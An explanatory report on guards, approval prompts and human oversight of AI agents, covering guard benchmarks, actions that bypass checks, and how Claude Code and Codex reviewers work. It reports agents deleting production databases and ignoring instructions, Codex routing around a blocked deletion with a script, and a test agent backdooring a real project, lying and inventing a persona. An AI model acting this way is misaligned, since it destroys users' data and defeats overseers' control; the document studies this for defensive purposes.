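| Test set | Main risks | Detection rate | False positive rate | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | Risk that builds up over many steps | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
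| AgentDojo | Prompt injection through tools | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
| Agent Security Bench | Direct and indirect attacks | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | Data leaks, credential abuse, unauthorised access | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

These rates are per session, so a safe session with one wrongly flagged step counts as one false positive. The team trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, though it tested on separate sessions, so the other three rows are a better guide to how the guard would perform in a new setting. The SafetyDrift percentages for all the guards are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test was small and that 3.7% may be a single false alarm.

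The team compared DreamGuard with six other guards: Llama Guard 4, PolicyGuard, GuardAgent, AgentDoG-1.5, SafePred and TRACES. On SafetyDrift, TRACES caught as many unsafe sessions as DreamGuard but also flagged a third of the safe ones. On ASSE-Security, PolicyGuard caught more than DreamGuard, 85.1%, but had over three times as many false positives. On AgentDojo, AgentDoG-1.5 struck a better balance between detection and false positives than DreamGuard, catching 76.6% of unsafe sessions with a false positive rate of 19.6%.

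DreamGuard's clearest advantage is speed. It averages 25 milliseconds per check, against about 10.6 seconds for SafePred, which uses a language model to reason about each action's consequences. For an invoice that takes 40 tool calls, the checks would add one second with DreamGuard and about seven minutes with SafePred. Lin and colleagues ran their experiments on a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and don't report costs.

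DreamGuard was also tested on a live agent in 100 cases. In the 48 unsafe cases, the agent avoided harm in 9 without a guard and in 35 with DreamGuard, so 13 still ended in harm. Of the 52 harmless cases, it completed 49 without a guard and 47 with DreamGuard.

### Why the history matters

Lin and colleagues give an example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and then creates a public link. Each step is routine in an office, but together they make a confidential document public. Neither team tested its guard on this sequence, but the likely result can be inferred from the two designs.

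ClawSentry's first tier would probably clear the first two steps. Its session rating rises after recent high-risk decisions or unusual bursts of calls, and these routine steps involve neither. The contextual reviewer can check the history to find where the file came from only if the rules treat the public link in the third step as sensitive enough to escalate. ClawSentry's memory would help only after a refusal, for instance if the agent then tried to share the same file through another tool.

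DreamGuard carries the history forward at every step. Suppose, with invented scores, that the three steps get immediate hazard scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and accumulated risk scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The guard smooths the accumulated scores in two ways. One is a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest score and starts from zero, which reaches 0.39 at the third step. The other is a plain average of the last three scores, 0.33. It then combines these with the immediate score:

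combined risk = 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.75

The combined risk rises from 0.23 to 0.41 to 0.75 over the three steps. With a hold threshold of 0.7, the guard stops the public link, although an immediate score of 0.4 looks unremarkable on its own. (The real guard also weights the three terms.)

In the published example of this kind, an agent patching a software dependency read three files, ran some searches and then tried to contact an outside website, which the test data marks as the hazard. DreamGuard correctly held this action, but its combined score showed no gradual build-up of risk. The score was 0.34 at the second step, fell to 0.007 just before the last step and then jumped to 0.92.

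Without its running summary, DreamGuard caught every unsafe session in ASSE-Security but also flagged 73.7% of the safe ones, up from 9.8% with the summary. In that test, the history mainly helped DreamGuard recognise when a suspicious-looking step was harmless.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks an agent's history against an explicit list of seven dangerous sequences, such as the stages of data theft, and raises the assessed risk when the steps occur in order. A reviewer can easily understand such an alert, but the guard will miss any sequence not on its list.

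### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are for harmful actions.

At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take about 34 hours a day, or more than four people working full time. A single reviewer could read 240 alerts in eight hours and, if they came in random order, would see about two of the nine real ones. Reviewers would also soon learn that alerts are nearly always harmless, which is how alert fatigue begins. Someone who approved every flagged action without reading the alert would be right more than 99% of the time but would let every attack through.

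For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless actions. None of the results above comes close to showing a rate that low, and a test with a few hundred harmless actions could not measure it.

Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide when harm is rare. In this example, a guard that allowed everything would be 99.99% accurate. Yang reports that AgentTrust gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and in 96.7% of another 630, with a delay of a few milliseconds. The second figure came after a patch to the rules, so Yang does not present it as a fresh test. A company cannot tell from either figure how many alerts it would get on an ordinary day.

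Adding a second check can reduce the number of alerts that people have to review. Suppose it examines the 1,009 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Reviewers then get about 58 alerts, of which 8 are real, and can read them all in under two hours, but the second check misses one real attack. The second check needs information that the first lacked, such as the user's instruction or the history of the session. If both checks make the same mistakes, the second will pass on most of the false alarms. It also can't catch the harmful action that the first check missed, because it only examines alerts.

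DreamGuard's false positive rates are per session, so they need converting before they can be compared with this example. If each session has 40 actions, the company runs 2,500 sessions a day. If ten of those sessions each contain one harmful action, DreamGuard would raise about 92 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones a day at its SafetyDrift rates. At its AgentDojo rates, it would raise about 730 false alarms and eight correct ones. By comparison, a guard with a 1% false positive rate per action would interrupt about a third of all safe 40-action sessions if its errors were independent.

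False alarms also do damage when no person is involved. In *HARDE* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues found that a guard model called at every step often blocked so many actions that agents couldn't finish their tasks. They divide the guard into three parts: a trigger that decides which actions need inspection, a monitor that inspects them, and feedback that helps the agent continue safely after a block. Another AI agent then tunes these parts for the specific risks.

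They measured the share of runs in which the attack failed and the agent completed its task. On SHADE-Arena, their hardest test, this share was 16% without a defence and 50% with the tuned guard. It fell to 36% without the trigger and to 15% without the feedback. These percentages are rough because SHADE-Arena has only 17 cases, and the team used three of them for tuning.

The best design also depended on which model served as the monitor. When the team put a smaller model into the guard that checks every step, the share of safe and successful runs on another test fell by more than 78%. The smaller model lost track of long sessions and blocked too much. Liu and colleagues found that it benefited more from fixed rules that decided clear cases first. A company that switches to a cheaper monitor should therefore expect to redesign and retest the guard around it.

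### Actions that no guard checks

A guard can judge only the actions that reach it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures this coverage and lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. Some are ordinary tool calls, while others are less visible, such as a background program that keeps running after the call that started it has ended.

They then consider eight arrangements of controls, from no control to one in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and networks. An action counts as checked if it passes through the control, as prevented if a separate barrier such as a network filter stops it, and as bypassed if it meets neither.

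The analysis found that a simple gateway between the agent and its online tools checks one of the 15 paths, and the permission checks inside a harness cover five. A kernel control could cover at least 13, but it can identify little about what an action means. In the invoice task, it would detect a connection to the bank but not the amount or the account number. Five of the paths bypass every check outside the kernel, so adding gateways and harness checks would not cover them.

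To test the analysis, the team ran a fixed script of 15 actions and compared each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. A harness check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, checked seven of those eight but missed every tool call. On these counts, adding ActPlane to the harness check and gateway would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the team did not run that combination. The script covers only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from analysis alone.

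Benchmark accuracy can't show whether actions could bypass the guard when the tester passes every action to the guard. This was the case in DreamGuard's main tests, where the guard received each step of a recorded session. ClawSentry's tests are more informative here, because an attack that bypassed the guard would still have counted as successful. But they cover only the tools and attacks in the benchmark, and a company's own installation may have other ways around the guard.

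Toyoda and colleagues classify ClawSentry as a type of gateway that fully checks three paths, but they relied on its documentation and did not run it. Its developers describe connections inside the coding agents that might let it check more. Only measurements on a working installation would show which paths it checks.

The share of harmful actions a guard stops is the share it checks multiplied by its detection rate on those. If the guard checks 7 of the company's 10 harmful actions a day and catches 90% of them, it stops an average of 6.3 a day, so its real detection rate is 63% rather than the benchmark's 90%. Even a guard that checks every action can allow a harmful payment if its policy is badly written.

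Before each measurement in these experiments, the team sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and continued only if the guard refused it and logged the refusal. This precaution would suit any company, because a daily test would reveal a guard that has stopped working. Ge and colleagues found in their survey that evidence from sustained operation is much scarcer than evidence from controlled tests, so companies have few other ways to find out how well guards work over time.

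### Approvals that are missing or out of date

Some safety rules are precise enough to check without a model's judgment. Runtime verification is an older technique that checks a running program against a formal rule. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies it to an agent that repairs computer systems after an incident. The software blocks a repair unless the last six recorded steps include an approval and the last three include a saved checkpoint.

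The limits of six and three are illustrative, but the same principle could apply to the invoice task. A rule could require the manager's approval to be less than an hour old when the payment is sent, in case the supplier's details have changed since the manager gave it. The evidence of approval has to come from the approval system itself, not from the agent's statement that it has approval.

Ferrando tested two monitors on seven scripted sequences containing 6 unsafe and 28 safe requests. One monitor tracked approvals and checkpoints, and the other inspected the content and destination of outgoing reports. Each alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six and blocked none of the safe ones. The monitors therefore complement each other, but the test is far too small and too closely matched to the monitors' rules to estimate a real false positive rate.

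A recent approval can be for a different incident. In a second experiment, the agent had approval for one incident and tried to send a report about another. The monitor blocked the report when its records included the incident's identity. When Ferrando removed that information, the monitor could not distinguish the two incidents and allowed the report. In a third version, the monitor could not see the approvals, and it blocked both legitimate reports.

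The software also has to treat an attempt differently from a completed action. If an agent requests a repair without approval, the guard should refuse the request, log the attempt and still allow a properly approved repair later. A monitor that treats the first violation as permanent would block everything from then on, which may be sensible after an attack but not after a mistake that somebody has corrected.

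Ferrando proves that a gate of this kind prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the gate.
- The gate handles actions one at a time, so that its record of what has already happened is correct.
- A mandatory check rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the check, really does stop the action.

The first condition, which raises the coverage problem again, failed at Railway. The second can fail when several agents work at once. If two agents each check a €5,000 daily limit before either payment goes through, both could spend the full amount.

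These checks add little time to a tool call. On a laptop-class chip, the first monitor added about 0.3 milliseconds, and eight monitors added about 0.9. The monitors in that test returned an answer immediately, so the figures leave out the time a real rule would need. They also leave out the wait for a person to respond to an approval request.

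## Approval prompts in coding agents

An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses a proposed action. Coding agents need a check like this because they run shell commands, which can install a program, publish a file or wipe a disk.

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. OpenAI's Codex asked less often, because it worked inside a sandbox and needed permission only to reach outside it. In either product, users who tired of the prompts could turn them off. That spring both companies added a middle option, in which a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic released auto mode in March, and OpenAI released auto-review in April.

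Delegation spread quickly. By the end of April, auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI. In August, a new release let users hand approvals to auto-review with a single command-line option (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans the same month, and by November it was the default for nearly all new interactive sessions.

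### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve almost all the prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share accepted at 93% in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Neither reports a sample size.

Anthropic thinks that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't show whether users are reviewing the requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests deserve a refusal. A developer who reads them all and refuses exactly those 30 has a 97% approval rate, and so does one who refuses 30 at random, but the second developer lets through about 29 of the requests that should be refused. Similarly, OpenAI's reviewing model approves around 99% of the requests it receives, which doesn't mean it fails to read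 them.

Anthropic also compares these prompts with the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. Users clearly read the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, whereas few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder. The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates therefore overstates how much attention people lose on routine prompts.

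Better evidence of fatigue comes from users who opted out of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. It also found that 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

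OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of them allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

To measure attention directly, someone has to plant dangerous commands among the prompts, and when Anthropic did this, its testers approved most of them.

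### How habits change with experience

People also use the prompts differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% for users with about ten sessions to about 9% for experienced ones, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki.

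One explanation for the higher interruption rate among experienced users is that they stop approving each step, watch the agent instead, and interrupt when something looks wrong. But people who approve every step have less reason to interrupt because they can refuse a step, so the rate might rise when they stop doing so, even if they pay no more attention than before. The Decoder reads the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their interruption rate nearly doubles, but they still let the agent carry on more than nine times in ten.

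Anthropic adds that the default settings required manual approval, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions are also unusually committed users and may have been more trusting from the start.

Watching a coding agent provides oversight only while the developer is there, and some runs are long enough that the developer may step away. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code runs (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

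### What the reviewing models see

Claude Code and Codex divide the work differently among rules, a reviewing model and a person. The Codex column describes auto-review as OpenAI documented it in May 2026.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading and searching files, most edits inside the project, and commands that a narrow rule allows | Anything the sandbox already permits |
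| Goes to the reviewing model | Most other shell commands, web requests, outside tools and work handed to other agents | Requests to leave the sandbox, for example to use the network or edit files elsewhere |
| What the model sees | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file | The user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results |
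| What the model does not see | The agent's own commentary and the results of tool calls | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the person again after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Anthropic hides the agent's commentary from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also hides tool results because they may contain injected instructions. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never reads the file, but it can still refuse the agent's attempt to send the passwords because the user never asked for that.

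A reviewer that doesn't see tool results can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Codex's reviewer can check this because it sees tool results, and it can also run read-only checks of its own. But an attacker who plants text in those results could mislead the reviewer as well as the agent.

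Anthropic tested giving its reviewer other inputs. The reviewer did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest of these actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Auto mode reviews actions in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding. A separate check scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

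Users can clear many of the blocks, but only with specific permission. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, while "force-push this branch" does. Some blocks, such as the one on sending private data outside, stay in place whatever the user says. Users can also set limits in conversation, so if someone writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until they lift the ban. The reviewer can lose that instruction when the software shortens a long conversation, but it does not lose a written deny rule this way.

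Anthropic's *Permission modes* also says that the harness refuses an action if the reviewer gives no answer, for example because a request times out, as ClawSentry does. In automated runs with nobody to ask, Anthropic originally ended the run after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total. By November it was letting the agent continue while the refused action stayed blocked. This avoids losing hours of work over a false alarm, but gives a hijacked agent more attempts.

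Codex tells its agent not to pursue a refused outcome by another route. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the user can approve a single retry of a refused action. The reviewer sees this approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March, for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

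| Test set | Number of actions | Error | Fast filter | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in the 10,000 real calls, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". That is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

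In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push. A careful person could make the same mistake, but the user who typed the request would know what they had meant. For this reason, Anthropic told people who were already reviewing every action carefully that auto mode might be a step backwards.

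OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection test, the refusal rate on that test fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer approved most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. They give no sample sizes. In their tests of harmless use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of sampled requests that users had approved, which measures agreement with those users. Some of the other 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that a tired employee had approved.

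For the August change of default, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm the user had not explicitly requested. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database (the live data behind a running service) appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

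The percentages also don't account for how often the systems flag each kind of session. At hypothetical rates of 10 flags per 1,000 manual sessions and 30 per 1,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have slightly more harmful sessions per 1,000 (0.72 against 0.63). Without the real flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode is safer overall.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every check off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. A reviewer's effect was easier to see in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol (137 of 720) succeeded with full access and no reviewer, compared with 5.83% (42) with auto-review. OpenAI had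 released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published these figures.

Neither reviewer examines everything. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, which auto-review does not check, or write a request that seems innocent.

### How Claude Code deleted a course database

On 26 February 2026, a month before auto mode appeared, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses, including a database of two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

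Grigorev managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a record, called a state file, of what it has already built. The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev wanted to add a second website. Claude Code advised keeping it separate, but he put both under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He was using a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of the existing site and began building everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.
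3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file across in an archive.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one. Terraform's record now described the live site, and Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the record. Grigorev thought this would remove the duplicates and let it run.

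The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Grigorev found out when the site stopped loading.

No permission prompt appeared, because Grigorev was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permissions, as he says in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Terraform normally lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this confirmation too. He did see the agent's proposal and had a chance to object, though his accounts differ on whether the agent announced what it would do, as he wrote, or asked him first, as he says in the interview.

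A prompt showing only the command "terraform destroy" would probably have made no difference, because he had already read the command and agreed to it. He lacked a list of what it would delete. Terraform's own confirmation would have shown him the production database by name.

Auto mode would probably have blocked the command. The current default rules forbid "terraform destroy" unless the user has specifically approved it, and Grigorev had told the agent not to touch production. But he believed at the time that the deletion was safe, and he could have cleared the block by explicitly approving it. The reviewer could not have corrected him because it doesn't receive the results of commands, so it would have lacked the contents of the new state file.

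Deletion protection would have been the most direct control. With it on, the cloud provider rejects any request to delete the database until someone switches the protection off, so one mistaken approval would not have been enough to delete the database. Grigorev has since turned it on, both in Terraform and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts the site. He notes that a command can still remove the protection, which is a reason to deny the agent permission to do so. Putting the new website in a separate cloud account would have gone further, because the agent would have had no access to the live site.

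Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The mistake made Terraform lose track of the site, but it could destroy everything only because both projects shared a setup and the backups depended on the database. AWS had kept a hidden copy and restored it after 24 hours. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform and rebuilds the database from a backup every night to check that it works. In his written account, he says he also reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself.

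### Many prompts or a few

The argument against asking users to approve every action is partly about the number of prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

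Reviewing 720 prompts for five seconds each would take a person an hour and teach them little about any of them. Spending two minutes on each of the three remaining questions would take six minutes. Asking for approval of every action also leads people to turn the checks off. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass permissions entirely.

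Supporters of prompts can accept all of this and still argue that agents should ask about fewer things. If an agent asks only before deleting a database or publishing private code, people see few enough questions to keep reading them. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this view some support. Both companies also leave some decisions to people. Codex still asks the user directly before it operates another application on their computer, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

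If selective prompts show the user only what the reviewing model refuses, no person sees the dangerous actions it misses. Claude Code lets users write rules that always trigger a prompt, and it applies them before the reviewing model decides. But the rules match the wording of a command, so a rule for "git push" misses the same command with an option between the two words. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway.

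The prompt also has to make the danger clear. Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case from October 2025 in which the developer Mike Wolak had Claude Code's prompts switched on. He approved a command without realising how much it would delete, and the software did not detect this either. The command deleted every file he owned on the system.

When an AI agent destroyed PocketOS's production data, the hosting company did not ask for confirmation first. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, says that the agent ignored written instructions never to take destructive actions unasked. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message. This would work however the agent phrased its command, as long as the agent had no access to the phone.

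A few prompts are easiest to justify when they come from the service that would carry out the deletion and list what would be lost. A message to Grigorev's phone saying that the courses database and all its backups were about to be deleted would have contradicted his belief that he was deleting duplicates, whereas a bare request to approve a command would not have. Reversible actions don't need such prompts. For many deletions, a 48-hour delay like Railway's is better still, because it protects even someone who reads the message and approves the deletion by mistake.

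A harness also needs a rule for prompts that nobody answers. Claude Code asks for approval when it detects a command that would delete a home folder or an entire disk, even in the mode that skips other prompts. In the terminal, the user has two minutes to respond before the harness refuses the command. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. The agent can therefore keep working unattended, and a missing answer is not treated as approval. Users of the mode that skips permissions can now turn off this prompt too, but Anthropic tells them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they can do without.

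## How well people catch harmful agent actions

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and two people stopped it. The agent was being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what advanced models can do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve security challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet.

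Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable by the intended route. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on the code-sharing site GitHub.

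### How two people stopped a malicious change

The project was myNetwork, a program that scans networks. Outsiders can suggest a change by opening a pull request on GitHub, where anyone can read the proposed code and comment on it, but the project doesn't change until a maintainer accepts the request. The agent had wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would give it control of a computer in its test.

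Claude Mythos 5's pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden code for installing malware. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the code checked its environment to avoid running during automated tests. A person reading the change could still find the hidden code.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, did so while looking for projects to contribute to, and posted a public warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, describes the argument that followed. The agent denied the accusation and created a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to vouch for the code. Demir began to wonder whether he had wrongly accused someone. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he then ran the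 code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

The maintainer could see the code, Demir's specific accusation and the replies from both accounts. Refusing meant losing one bug fix, while accepting could have infected the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the program, so a serious doubt was reason enough to refuse. Even if the maintainer had done nothing, the code would have stayed out. By contrast, an agent running with its approval prompts switched off acts unless someone interrupts it.

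AISI credits human vigilance but warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and that no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its staff learned of the activity on 28 July, up to three days after it began, when a general security alert picked up traffic through the anonymity network Tor. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In a later test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried similar tactics on simulated projects, as Gooding (2026) reports in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply Chain Attacks*.

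To measure a detection rate, researchers have to give people agents with known faults and count how many faults the people catch, because a single incident cannot provide a rate.

### Noticing a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip. In the hiring task, a hidden note in a résumé manipulated the agent's ranking of the candidates. The researchers did not tell participants to look for attacks. Afterwards, they asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

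The team also compared three kinds of warning. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of people noticed something. This rose to 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies, and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the person when the agent produced suspicious output. Even with that alert, three-quarters of people noticed nothing, so a company can't assume that an alert from a runtime guard will lead to a refusal.

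The alert helped most when people could check the output easily. Compared with the single notice, it raised the share of people who noticed from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel plans and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Even after an alert, people had to compare several prices and routes to check a travel plan.

Warnings could also backfire. Many people who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

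The comparison between the reminder and the alert is weak. Li and colleagues give group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 in their text but 183, 60 and 60 in their tables. With 60 people in each group, the gap between 20% and 25% is three people. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure a false positive rate. Some people who answered "unsure" might have said the same about an agent that had not been attacked.

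### Checking without finding the fault

People can also check an agent's work and still miss problems in it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault but passed the automated checks. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

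People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with available results. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory automated check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases people produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of these they did not recognise what it meant.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. If a customer has a €50 charge and a €50 refund, the code gives a balance of €50 instead of zero. Testing that case can reveal the fault at once, but someone who tests a cancelled charge instead will see a correct answer and may conclude that the code works.

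People's confidence did not indicate whether they had found the fault. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, with people averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code.

Skill helped too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. In Li and colleagues' study, technical specialists noticed slightly fewer attacks than other people (6.8% against 9.6% with the single notice), a difference of a few people. The two results are compatible, because knowing Python helps someone find a fault in Python code but doesn't prompt them to ask whether an outsider has tampered with the agent.

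Dissanayake and colleagues also gave people tasks in which the automated checks visibly failed. People caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the extra care after a failure may fade quickly.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers take a similar shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. This is risky if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests, because both may reflect the same misunderstanding of a requirement.

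### What a clearer screen changes

If people miss faults because an agent's records are long and hard to read, a better display should help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* with an agent that uses a web browser to answer questions. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. People noticed the estimate in three of those attempts but still did not reach the right answer.

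The second study compared three new summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the tasks were. But the format may also matter, because people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

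For the third study, the team added the requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked each one to the relevant step. Each participant judged four answers with each version, half of which were wrong. Participants took 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. Their overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77.1% (37 of 48).

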